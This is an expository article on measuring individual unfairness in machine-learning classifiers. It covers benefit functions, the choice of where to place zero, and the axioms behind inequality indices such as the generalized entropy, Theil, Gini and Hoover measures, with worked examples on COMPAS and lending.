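# Measuring and limiting individual unfairness with benefit functions and moral axioms

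## What it means to measure unfairness person by person

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer systems that make or guide decisions about people can treat them unjustly, and of what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives two typical examples, a bank using an algorithm to decide who gets a loan and a state using one to help decide which inmates to release on parole. Many researchers compare groups, and look for systems that serve women worse than men or Black defendants worse than white ones. Others compare individuals, and in 2018 some of them proposed a way to measure individual unfairness. They scored how well a system treats each person, called that score the person's benefit, and combined all the benefits into one number. They took their formulas from economists studying income distribution, who had derived them from stated moral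 principles, or axioms.

### Labels, predictions and four kinds of result

Developers build most of these systems with supervised learning. They start from a set of past cases, the training data, each of which pairs facts about a person (the features) with the outcome that followed (the label). *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the features are a defendant's age, gender and number of earlier arrests, and the label is whether the defendant went on to violate bail. A learning algorithm then searches a large class of candidate rules for one that makes as few mistakes as possible on those cases. The simplest measure of mistakes, the 0-1 loss, counts the cases in which the predicted label differs from the true one. The chosen rule is the model, and it predicts a new person's label from the features alone.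 A model that chooses among a few fixed labels, such as yes and no, is a classifier.

With two labels, a decision has four possible results. Here 1 is the favourable label (the loan, the release) and 0 is the unfavourable one. A true positive is a favourable decision for someone whose true label is 1 (deserving), and a true negative is an unfavourable decision for someone whose true label is 0 (undeserving). The other two results are errors. A false positive is a favourable decision for an undeserving person, such as a loan to a borrower who will default, and a false negative is an unfavourable decision for a deserving person. Much writing on crime prediction instead treats "high risk" as the positive label, which swaps the names of the two errors.

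Speicher and colleagues assume that the labels reflect the truth, so they treat a person's label as what that person deserves. This is a strong assumption, because training data may carry the biases of the society it came from, as Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) warn in their Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. If a label is biased, any measure that treats it as what the person deserves will carry the same bias.

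### What group fairness requires

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes group fairness as one of two dominant notions of fairness in the literature. Group fairness requires some chosen quality of the decisions, q, to have the same value when computed separately for each group, so that q(group 1) = q(group 2), and likewise for every other pair of groups.

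The requirement depends on the choice of q. If q is the share of people who receive the favourable decision, the requirement is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity. Equalized odds constrains two error rates at once, the false positive rate (the share of undeserving people who receive the favourable decision) and the false negative rate (the share of deserving people who do not).

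The best-known dispute in the field centred on the error rates of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Procaccia and de Raaij reproduce figures from the news organisation ProPublica. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of African Americans as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of African Americans as lower risk, against 47.7% of white defendants.

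A classifier can treat groups equally and still treat the people in them very unfairly. Procaccia and de Raaij imagine two groups of four, each with two qualified and two unqualified members. A classifier gets everyone in one group right and everyone in the other group wrong. Half of each group receives the favourable decision, so statistical parity holds. Equalized odds would catch this case, but it has its own problem. Suppose a bank has risk scores that are correct for every group and lends to everyone above a fixed threshold. That policy satisfies equalized odds only if the groups are equally qualified on average or every applicant's future is certain. Real populations rarely meet either condition, so a designer usually has to choose among models that each fail some test.

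### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, moved the comparison from groups to pairs of people. Their principle is that people who are alike for the task at hand should receive alike predictions. To make it exact they use two distances. The distance d(x, y) expresses how different persons x and y are for the purpose of the decision. The classifier M may use chance, so it gives each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, and the distance D expresses how different two such sets are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

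D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is called a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If one applicant has a 70% chance of a loan and another has a 60% chance, D is 0.1. The classifier treats this pair unfairly if the applicants differ by less than 0.1 in what matters for lending, and fairly otherwise.

The moral judgment lies in the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues want d to capture how similar people truly are, but concede that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the result open to public debate. Many different classifiers can satisfy the condition for the same d. If d is based on creditworthiness, for example, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another people with bad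 credit, and both can satisfy the condition. A classifier that gives everybody identical chances can also satisfy it, but is useless for lending. Dwork and colleagues therefore assign a loss to each possible decision about each person, and select the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. With the distance D just described, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

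### Which of two unfair models is worse?

A condition of this kind sorts classifiers into fair and unfair. Speicher and colleagues wanted to compare classifiers that are all unfair, and they illustrated the difficulty with an example of ten people in three groups, g1 to g3. Label 1 is again the favourable one.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
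| Group | g1 | g1 | g2 | g2 | g2 | g2 | g3 | g3 | g3 | g3 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the ten people deserve the favourable decision. Classifier 1 denies it to two of them (persons 4 and 10) and grants it to two undeserving people (5 and 6). Classifier 2 denies it to three deserving people (1, 4 and 7) and grants it to three undeserving ones (2, 3 and 8). If people with the same true label ought to receive the same prediction, both classifiers are unfair, but a yes-or-no condition doesn't measure how unfair each one is.

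Counting or ranking the violations does not distinguish the two classifiers. If the distance d is 0 between two people with the same true label and 1 between everyone else, only the twenty same-label pairs can violate the condition. Classifier 1 splits the deserving people three to two, which violates the condition for 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and the undeserving people two to three, which violates it for another 6. Classifier 2 also has 6 violations in each group, so both classifiers have 12. The totals match because the count depends only on how a classifier divides each group, and accepting three of five deserving people produces as many violations as accepting two. The worst violation is also equally severe for both, since in each case it is a pair of equally deserving people with opposite decisions.

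The group measures produce no ties, but their results conflict. The next table shows the largest gap between any two of the three groups on four common measures, calculated from the rates Speicher and colleagues report.

| Largest gap between groups | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| False negative rate | 1.00 | 0.67 |
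| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Judged by acceptance, classifier 1 is perfectly fair and classifier 2 is not, but judged by false negatives or accuracy, classifier 1 is less fair. Classifier 1 makes fewer errors, four against six, but the number of errors measures overall accuracy rather than fairness. It counts an undeserved loan the same as an undeserved refusal, so it can't distinguish a model that refuses four deserving people from one that refuses two deserving people and lends to two undeserving ones.

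Which is more unfair, and by how much? The answer matters because several fairness conditions cannot all hold at once in most populations, so someone has to pick the least unfair model available. Developers also trade accuracy against fairness during training, but Speicher and colleagues object that the fairness proxies they use are each specific to one type of model, so the trade-offs can't be compared across types. Their proposal needs only the labels and the predictions. It converts each person's true and predicted labels into a benefit and measures how unequal the ten benefits are.

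### From incomes to predictions

Economists had faced a similar problem long before. They had many ways to summarize the spread of incomes, and in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, the British economist Hugh Dalton (1920) asked how to choose among them. Dalton set out "general principles, which shall serve as tests" and judged the available measures by them. Under one of these, the principle of transfers, inequality falls when income moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the transfer is not so large that it more than reverses their positions.

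If four people have incomes of 1, 2, 6 and 7, the mean is 4 and the mean deviation, the average distance from the mean, is 2.5. If the richest person gives 0.5 to the next richest, both have 6.5, but the mean deviation is still 2.5 because the gain and the loss both happen above the mean and cancel out. Dalton therefore called it a bad measure. The standard deviation, which squares the distances first, does fall, and it passed the test "with distinction".

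A principle used in this way is an axiom. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, describes axioms as formal statements of the principles used to judge a distribution. An axiom here is a value judgement precise enough to test a formula against, rather than something self-evident, as the word suggests in mathematics. The choice of axioms determines which formulas are acceptable. Dalton held that raising all incomes in the same proportion makes a society less unequal. The standard axiom today is scale invariance, under which such a raise leaves inequality unchanged. Cowell also mentions a rival axiom, under which inequality stays the same when everyone gains the same number of dollars.

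Dalton tested existing formulas, whereas a characterization theorem starts from a list of axioms and proves that only formulas of a certain form can satisfy them all. *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) proves a famous one. One of its axioms is that total inequality equals the inequality between groups plus a weighted sum of the inequality within them. Combined with scale invariance and some fairly weak conditions on the form of the index, this axiom leaves a single family of measures with one adjustable parameter. Someone who dislikes the resulting number then has to say which axiom to give up. Such a theorem shows what follows from accepting the axioms, but it doesn't show that they are right.

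Dalton's second idea was a reason to care about inequality. An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so an unequal distribution produces less welfare than the same total income could. According to Hauser's *Welfare, state, and values* (2023), economists neglected this value-based approach for almost five decades. Anthony Atkinson revived it in 1970. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, he looked for the income that, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution, and measured inequality as the proportion by which that income falls short of the mean. The formula has a parameter for the strength of one's aversion to inequality, which makes the value judgement explicit. According to *Inequality and economics* (2017), a memorial essay from LIS, a research centre for income data, Atkinson's paper also established that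 one can convert any social welfare function into an inequality index, and vice versa.

Two 2018 papers with authors in common brought these measures to machine learning. Speicher and colleagues applied the inequality indices. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, applied the welfare functions, again using axioms to narrow the choice to a family with one parameter. Both papers replace income with a person's benefit. The field has not settled on any definition of fairness, and Procaccia and de Raaij count dozens of proposals over the past decade. But *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) still includes the index from Speicher and colleagues in a review of the relevant metrics.

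An inequality index measures how much people's benefits differ, and is zero whenever everyone has the same benefit. If one model gives each person a benefit of 1 and another gives each person 0.8, the index is zero for both. A welfare function ranks the first model higher because it also counts how much everyone gets.

The steps are the same whichever family of measures an analyst prefers. The analyst first defines the benefit, because a prediction, unlike an income, is not already an amount, and someone must decide what a wrongful refusal is worth compared with a deserved one. The analyst then chooses the axioms, and with them the formula. The next step is to compute the measure for an existing model and see how much of the unfairness lies between groups and how much within them. A developer can also build the measure into training, as a minimum for welfare or a maximum for inequality, so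 that the learning algorithm searches only among models that respect the limit. The last step is to test the measure itself by checking whether people, on reflection, would agree with its ranking of which models are more unfair.

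## Deciding what counts as a benefit

The first step is to choose a benefit function, a rule that uses a person's true and predicted labels to assign a number to how well the decision treats them. Much of the moral judgement in these measures lies in choosing this rule, and changing it can reverse which of two models is judged more unfair.

### The standard scores

Speicher and colleagues compare the label a person receives with the label the person deserves. If y is the true label and ŷ the predicted one, the person's benefit is

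b = ŷ − y + 1.

A false positive gives a person a benefit of 2, any correct decision gives 1, and a false negative gives 0. Listing these benefits for the ten people in the earlier example gives classifier 1's benefit vector, (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0).

A perfectly accurate classifier gives everyone a benefit of 1, so there is no inequality to measure. The scores also distinguish a classifier from its exact opposite, which the similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues does not. Speicher and colleagues point out that a classifier that satisfies that condition still does so if all its predictions are flipped. A program that released exactly the defendants who would violate their release could therefore count as fair. Under the standard scores, everyone who should stay in custody would get 2 and everyone who should go free would get 0.

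Other scores reproduce the familiar group conditions. The table follows Speicher and colleagues. A dash means that the calculation excludes people with that result.

| Fairness notion | What must be equal | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | False positive rate | – | 1 | 0 | – |
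| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Calibration | Share of acceptances that are undeserved | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Calibration | Share of refusals that are undeserved | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Statistical parity | Share accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual fairness | Each person's benefit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For the group notions, the analyst averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. With the statistical parity scores, a group's average is the share of its members whom the classifier accepts. Classifier 1 accepts half of each group, so all three averages are 0.5 and there is no inequality between groups. With the accuracy scores, the averages are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.75, even though the labels, predictions and index are the same.

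Speicher and colleagues say that a fairness notion determines which results are better than others, but that the exact values depend on the context and may be hard to work out. The index also requires that no benefit be negative, and that at least one be positive because the formula divides by the average benefit. If everyone deserves a loan and a model refuses everyone, all the standard benefit scores are 0 and the index is undefined.

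### How much freedom the scores leave

Nothing in the mathematics requires equal steps from 0 to 1 to 2. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari and colleagues allow any positive benefit function of the form

b(y, ŷ) = c<sub>y</sub>ŷ + d<sub>y</sub>,

where the constants c and d may differ between deserving and undeserving people. The function is linear in the prediction, which keeps the training problem easy to solve. This looks like a restriction, but they prove that with two labels it can express any four scores. A deserving person can only be refused (ŷ = 0), which scores d<sub>1</sub>, or accepted (ŷ = 1), which scores c<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>1</sub>. So d<sub>1</sub> is the score for a false negative, and c<sub>1</sub> is the score for a true positive minus that. For undeserving people, d<sub>0</sub> is the score for a true negative, and c<sub>0</sub> is the score for a false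 positive minus that. In geometric terms, each true label has only two points to fit, and a straight line passes through any two points.

Heidari and colleagues used this freedom in an experiment on the COMPAS data. They gave a false negative a benefit of 0, a correct decision 1 and a false positive 1.5, so an undeserved favour counted for half as much as an undeserved refusal.

They do impose an order on the scores. A benefit should express the signed discrepancy between what a person gets and what the person deserves, and this requires

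false negative < true negative ≤ true positive < false positive.

The accuracy scores break this order because a false positive scores lower than a true negative. The statistical parity scores also break it, since deserved and undeserved acceptances both score 1.

The "≤" in the middle lets an analyst treat a deserving applicant who gets a loan as better off than an undeserving one who is correctly refused. That is plausible, but it means that even a classifier that makes no mistakes produces unequal benefits, which an inequality index will count as unfairness. Anyone who wants perfect accuracy to count as perfectly fair has to assign both kinds of correct decision the same benefit, as the standard function does.

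When the prediction is a quantity such as a salary, there are infinitely many possible results to score. Heidari and colleagues list three candidates:

- **Difference:** ŷ − y. Someone who deserves 50 and gets 40 fares the same as someone who deserves 100 and gets 90, since both are 10 short.
- **Ratio:** ŷ/y. The same two people now score 0.8 and 0.9, so the lower-paid person fares worse. The ratio has no value when the deserved amount is zero.
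- **Logarithmic:** log(1 + e<sup>ŷ − y</sup>). This is always positive. It is about 0.69 for a correct prediction, 0.31 for one that is 1 too low and 1.31 for one that is 1 too high, so an excess moves the score further than an equal shortfall.

The logarithmic form is not linear in the prediction, so their training method can't use it. The plain difference can be negative, so for their regression experiment on crime rates in American communities, they rescaled the labels to run from 0 to 1 and used ŷ − y + 1. The rescaling is part of the benefit function because the effect of adding 1 depends on the unit. Adding 1 to a salary gap has a large effect if the unit is a hundred thousand dollars and almost none if it is a dollar.

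### Where to put zero

Unlike income, a benefit has no natural zero. According to *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2022), the standard function adds 1 to keep benefits from being negative. Adding 2 would also do this, but it can change the conclusion about fairness.

Suppose two models judge the same 20 people. Model P's only mistakes are three false positives, and model Q's only mistakes are two false negatives. The table gives each model's unfairness on the generalized entropy index, the measure Speicher and colleagues use, with its sensitivity parameter α set to 2.

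| Scores for a false negative, a correct decision and a false positive | Model P | Model Q | More unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the standard "+1") | 0.0482 | 0.0556 | Q |
| 0, 1, 1.5 (the COMPAS experiment) | 0.0138 | 0.0556 | Q |
| 1, 2, 3 ("+2") | 0.0138 | 0.0125 | P |

With "+1", Q is slightly more unfair than P. With "+2", P is slightly more unfair than Q, although nobody's treatment has changed. With the COMPAS scores, Q is four times as unfair as P.

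At α = 2, the index equals the variance of the benefits (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by twice the square of the mean. Adding a constant to everyone's benefit raises the mean but leaves the variance at 0.1275 for P and 0.09 for Q. When benefits are close to zero, Q's smaller mean makes its index higher. As the constant grows, the ratio of the two means approaches 1, and P's larger variance makes its index higher. If each step between scores is 1, the ranking reverses when a correct decision scores about 1.41.

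Jin and colleagues generalize the standard function to a(ŷ − y) + c, where c is the score for a correct decision and a is the size of the step. They require c − a to be at least 1, so even a false negative scores 1 or more. This excludes the standard scores, and with a step of 1 the smallest constant it allows is the "+2" of the table. But the requirement doesn't determine which model is more unfair. Multiplying all benefits by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so only the ratio of c to a matters. A step of 10 with c = 11 also meets the requirement, and it makes Q the more unfair model again, with an index of 0.045 against 0.041. Jin and colleagues base their guidance on a and c on how closely the index on a sample matches its value in the whole population. That is a reasonable statistical concern, but it is unrelated to how badly a wrongful refusal treats someone.

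The choice between "+1" and "+2" has a moral meaning. A wrongly refused person has no benefit under "+1", but under "+2" has half the benefit of someone the model treats correctly. "+1" may suit wrongful detention and "+2" a missed discount, but neither is right for every decision.

An analyst who publishes an index value should therefore publish the four scores with it, explain why they fit the case, and preferably fix them before seeing any results. The report should also include the counts of false positives and false negatives, so that readers can recompute the index under other scores. It also helps to recompute the ranking over the whole range of scores that someone could reasonably defend. If P beats Q throughout, the ranking is a finding about the models. If the ranking changes within that range, the report should give the crossing point, here about 1.41, and say which judgement about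 the scores favours which model.

### When the label is not what the person deserves

All of these scores treat the true label as what the person deserves. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler et al., 2022) describes two ways a label can misrepresent what ought to guide a decision. First, the indicator may be poorly chosen. A hospital that wants to treat patients according to need may use their past medical spending as a sign of need, but poor patients spend less than wealthy patients who are equally ill. Second, the chosen indicator may be poorly measured. A probation panel may want to know how often people reoffend but have only arrest records, and in the United States Black people are more likely to be arrested than white people who reoffend at the same rate.

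The index can't detect either problem. Suppose a poor patient needs treatment but is labeled 0 because of low spending. If the model refuses treatment, the benefit function treats the decision as correct and gives the patient a score of 1, when the true score is 0. A model that reproduced the biased labels perfectly would give everyone a score of 1 and have an index of zero.

Even an accurate label can depend on luck. One borrower defaults after losing a job in a factory closure, while an equally careful borrower at another factory repays. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) use the similar example of drunk driving in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. The law holds all drunk drivers accountable for the risk they take, although only some of them crash. If the label records crashes, then which drivers count as deserving worse treatment depends on chance.

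That paper addresses the problem with an idea from political philosophy, equality of opportunity. (The group condition called "equal opportunity" in the table above is much narrower.) Economists who model the idea divide the influences on a person's life into effort and circumstance. "Effort" covers everything the person may be held accountable for, which can include talent, and circumstance covers the rest, such as race or family background. Heidari and colleagues define two quantities. The effort-based utility d is what the person should receive based on the accountable factors alone, and the actual utility a is what the person receives under the model. The difference, u = a − d, is the person's advantage. Opportunity is equal if people with the same d have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

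If d is the true label and a is the prediction, the advantage is ŷ − y, which is the standard benefit without the "+1". Heidari and colleagues prove that in this case their condition is the same as equalized odds. Using equalized odds therefore means assuming that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. They warn that true labels at best reflect the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have tainted. Statistical parity follows from assuming that everyone is equally deserving. Predictive value parity requires that, among people with the same prediction, the same share in every group have the favourable label, and it treats the prediction as the measure of desert. On this account, incompatible fairness conditions often express incompatible moral views, so there is usually little reason to want them all.

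The natural fix is to replace y with d in the benefit function, but d can be understood in more than one way. Suppose that years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the view that Heidari and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, Alice and Bob should have equal job prospects because their effort is equal. On the luck egalitarian view, which they take from the economist John Roemer, circumstance partly determines how much education women get, so each person should be compared with others of the same gender. Alice and Ben each rank first among those of their gender, so they should have equal prospects. Bob ranks second and may get a worse job than Alice, although they studied equally long.

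Nobody can observe d directly, so someone has to estimate it after sorting people's features into effort and circumstance. Roemer proposed that societies do this sorting democratically, and Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected. Their framework makes the assumption about desert explicit, but it can't be used to calculate a number until others have settled the political question of which features count as effort.

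Kuppler and colleagues would keep desert out of the prediction. They separate a prediction step, in which an algorithm estimates some fact about each person, from a decision step, in which an institution uses the estimates to allocate a good. In their view, a prediction is fair if its errors do not depend systematically on any characteristic of the person. An allocation is just if it follows a well-justified principle, and they discuss four: equality, desert, need and efficiency. For example, a university could predict how often colleagues will cite each researcher's work and invite the top tenth to job interviews because they deserve it. It could also use the same predictions to offer career support to the bottom tenth because they need it. A high prediction would help a researcher get an interview but hurt their chance of getting career support, so the benefit depends on the decision as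 well as the prediction.

They also object to using equality of opportunity to judge predictions. They argue that the principle regulates access to goods such as jobs, and that a prediction error is not a good. This argument is convincing when an official weighs the prediction against other considerations, but much weaker when the prediction alone determines the decision. If a lender's program refuses every applicant it labels 0, for example, an error is a wrongly refused loan, so the distribution of errors affects who gets loans.

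The two approaches also treat bad luck differently. If a model's mistakes fall on people entirely at random, its predictions are fair by Kuppler and colleagues' definition. But the people it wrongly refuses still end up with less than everyone else, and an inequality index measures that gap as unfairness.

### Whose valuation counts

A defendant awaiting trial wants to be released, whatever risk they pose. Society prefers accurate decisions, and may consider releasing a dangerous person worse than detaining a harmless one. Speicher and colleagues say that a benefit function can reflect either point of view. The standard scores reflect the defendant's point of view, since they assign the highest benefit to a dangerous person who is released. In their work on welfare, Heidari and colleagues also measure how a decision benefits the person subject to it. They contrast this with "immediate utility",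 which measures a policy's effect on society, for example by counting the crimes it prevents and subtracting the cost of detention.

The choice can matter even more than the position of zero. Suppose models P and Q decide on pretrial release. P releases three dangerous people, and Q detains two harmless ones. If society scores a correct decision 1, a wrongful detention 0.5 and a wrongful release 0, P's index is 0.088 and Q's is 0.012. P is then about seven times as unfair as Q, whereas Q was the more unfair model under the standard scores.

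An inequality index probably should not use society's scores, though. In such an index, a low score is supposed to mean that a person has fared worse than others. A dangerous defendant who is released scores 0 here but has not fared badly. The release harms future victims, whom the index does not include. It seems better to score the outcomes for defendants and account for public safety separately, for instance in the loss that the model minimizes.

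It can be hard to tell what benefits a person, even from their own point of view. The standard scores treat an undeserved loan as a benefit, but a borrower who can't repay it may be worse off. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025) measure benefit with a "happiness" function that can use all of a person's features, as well as the group, the true label and the decision. They choose a new function for each application. An income estimate might need one function when a lender uses it and another when a tax office does, since only the loan applicant wants a high estimate. For one set of loans, they score an approval as the expected return on the money minus the interest, and a refusal as zero.

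In another test, Pichler and colleagues simulated applicants for large loans. Women asked for $50,000 more than men on average but had the same chance of approval, so the average woman received more money than the average man. Adjusting the decisions to equalize acceptance rates or error rates made the funding gap wider. When they then used the amount of money each person received as the benefit, they could close the gap while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

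However, none of the three functions they try includes the true label, so an undeserved approval counts the same as a deserved one. They also compare only group averages, which they say can overlook people whose preferences differ from their group's. Their functions would not always suit an individual index either. One of them starts at 100 for a prediction of high income and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the hours the person works each week. The result is negative for everyone predicted to have a low income, so an analyst would first have to add a constant and would face the problem of the zero again.

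Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, move further from loans and jobs to study platforms that rank posts and rate users. The good at stake there is epistemic standing, meaning whether others see, hear and believe a person. They describe an injustice as the gap between an ideal and an actual condition, for example between a speaker's reliability and the credibility the speaker receives. Unlike Heidari and colleagues, they use the absolute value of the gap, so a person who gets too much credibility has the same deficit as one who gets too little by the same amount. They leave modelling such excesses to future work.

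Quaresmini and colleagues use generalized entropy and several other indices to measure inequality in either a resource, such as a driver's rating on a ride-hailing platform, or an outcome of the platform's decisions, such as the number of well-paid rides the driver gets. In a simulation of 100 users in two groups, they compared a platform that repeatedly boosted the influence of one group with a platform that boosted users at random. Random boosts caused the larger rise in the overall inequality of attention, the resource. The outcome was the users' opinions, and there the boosts to one group caused more inequality, with an Atkinson index of 0.112 against 0.092 for random boosts and 0.096 for no boosts. Which policy looks worse therefore depends on which quantity is measured. It is also hard to see why a higher number on an opinion scale should count as a benefit to anyone, and Quaresmini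 and colleagues call the validity of such stand-ins a central challenge.

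## Choosing axioms for a measure of inequality

Once everyone has a benefit, the analyst needs an inequality index I, which turns the benefit vector b = (b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>n</sub>) into a single number that is lower for fairer models. Many indices exist, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Jin and colleagues set out the seven axioms that Shorrocks used in 1980 to narrow the choice to a single family. Most of these axioms express a moral judgement, but one is little more than a mathematical convenience. An axiom is easiest to understand through a measure it excludes, because an analyst who accepts the axiom gives up that measure.

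### Four axioms about people and gaps

Anonymity, also called symmetry, requires that the index stay the same however the benefits are rearranged among people. For example, I(b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub>) = I(b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>3</sub>). A wrongful refusal therefore counts the same whoever suffers it. Speicher and colleagues note that the similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues does not satisfy anonymity because it depends on people's features. Suppose three applicants all deserve a loan, and the first two are nearly identical while the third is very different. A bank that refuses only the third can satisfy the similarity condition, but a bank that refuses only the second violates it. The benefits are (1, 1, 0) at the first bank and (1, 0, 1) at the second, so every anonymous index gives the two banks the same value.

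Population invariance requires that I(b′) = I(b) whenever b′ consists of k copies of b, which allows comparisons between populations of different sizes. It treats unfairness as a matter of proportions, so a bank with ten times as many applicants and the same pattern of mistakes is equally unfair. The axiom excludes the sum of squared distances from the mean, which is 2 for the benefits (0, 1, 2) and 4 for (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2). Dividing the sum by the number of people makes it satisfy the axiom. Cowell notes that under this axiom and anonymity, the index depends only on the share of people at each benefit level. For the standard scores, a model's index therefore depends only on the share of people who are false positives and the share who are false negatives.

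Under Dalton's transfer principle, the index must fall when an amount δ of benefit moves from a person with benefit b<sub>j</sub> to a person with a lower benefit b<sub>i</sub>, where 0 < δ < (b<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)/2 so that they keep their order. Loan applicants can't transfer part of a decision to one another, so in this setting the principle applies to comparisons between two models with the same average benefit. For example, correcting one wrongful refusal and one undeserved approval changes the benefits from (0, 2) to (1, 1), as if one unit had moved from the second person to the first.

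This axiom excludes the Hoover index, the share of all benefit that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. The index is the mean deviation divided by twice the mean, so it has the flaw that Dalton found in the mean deviation: a transfer between two people who are both above average doesn't affect it. This flaw is serious for decisions because, under the standard scores, the Hoover index of a model that makes at least as many false negatives as false positives is the share of people it wrongly refuses. A model that wrongly refuses two people out of ten has an index of 0.2, even if it also wrongly accepts one or two others.

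The fourth axiom requires that I(b) = 0 if everyone has the same benefit, and I(b) > 0 otherwise. This rules out the error rate as an inequality index. Under the standard scores, the error rate is the average distance of people's benefits from 1. If a bank lends to ten applicants who should all be turned down, its error rate is 100%, but everyone has a benefit of 2, so an inequality index must be zero. The index must also be zero when everyone fares equally badly, which is the source of the "levelling down" objection to inequality indices.

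### Scale, groups and smoothness

Scale invariance requires I(λb) = I(b) for every λ > 0. The measure then depends on how large each person's benefit is compared with the average, and changing the unit has no effect. The variance fails this axiom because scoring the results 0, 10 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 2 makes it a hundred times larger. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean fixes this.

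Decomposability is the axiom that does most to narrow the field. Divide the population into any set of groups, where group g has n<sub>g</sub> members, benefits b<sup>g</sup> and average benefit μ<sub>g</sub>. There must then be weights w<sub>g</sub>, which depend only on the sizes and averages of the groups, such that

I(b) = Σ w<sub>g</sub> I(b<sup>g</sup>) + V.

Here Σ means a sum over all groups, and V is the value the index would take if everyone received their group's average. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, explains the appeal of decomposability using the regions of a country. If inequality rises in one region and falls in none, while the regions' populations and average incomes stay the same, people would expect national inequality to rise, and a decomposable index always rises in this case.

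The Gini index, probably the best-known measure of income inequality, does not. It is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. In the example below, the middle member of the first group gives 1 to the lowest member and 2 to the highest.

| | First group's benefits | Second group's benefits | Gini of first group | Gini of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 7, 10 | 3, 3 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
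| After | 2, 4, 12 | 3, 3 | 0.370 | 0.350 |

The first group becomes more unequal and the second stays perfectly equal, yet the overall Gini falls, because the effect of a transfer on the Gini depends on how many places apart the two people are in the ranking. Within the first group, each transfer is between neighbours, so the upward transfer of 2 outweighs the downward transfer of 1. In the whole population, the two members of the second group rank between the lowest and middle members of the first, so the downward transfer crosses three places instead of one and outweighs the upward transfer.

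Not everyone will think this disqualifies the Gini. Cowell finds it compelling that the Gini can be defined as a gap between two random people, and someone who thinks of unfairness as a comparison between pairs might well agree. But with the Gini, they can't split a model's unfairness exactly into a part between groups and a part within them.

The last axiom is smoothness. The index and its second derivatives must be continuous, so the index may have no jumps or kinks. Forbidding jumps makes some moral sense, because a tiny change in one person's benefit should not transform the verdict on a model. The share of people with less than the average benefit fails because it can jump in this way. Forbidding kinks is harder to motivate. It excludes every measure built from absolute differences, including the Hoover and Gini indices, but mostly it makes the proof easier. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality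 Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, later derived the decomposable indices without assuming that they have derivatives, so an analyst doesn't need to defend the ban on kinks on moral grounds.

### The family that remains

Shorrocks's theorem is that the measures satisfying all seven axioms are exactly the generalized entropy indices and their positive multiples. With μ for the average benefit and α for the sensitivity parameter, the index is

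I<sub>α</sub>(b) = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] Σ [(b<sub>i</sub>/μ)<sup>α</sup> − 1],

where the sum runs over all n people. The formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so these two cases take the values that it approaches:

I<sub>0</sub>(b) = (1/n) Σ ln(μ/b<sub>i</sub>),

I<sub>1</sub>(b) = (1/n) Σ (b<sub>i</sub>/μ) ln(b<sub>i</sub>/μ).

The first is the mean log deviation and the second is the Theil index, after the econometrician Henri Theil, who introduced both in 1967.

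The axioms rule out every other index. Decomposability means that an analyst can work out the total from each group's size, average and index, without going back to the individuals. Cowell explains that the index must therefore depend on an average of separate contributions, one from each person, which are functions of that person's benefit and the overall mean. Scale invariance then reduces these two quantities to their ratio, r = b<sub>i</sub>/μ, so the index depends on the average of f(r) for some function f. The remaining step is to find which functions satisfy the axioms.

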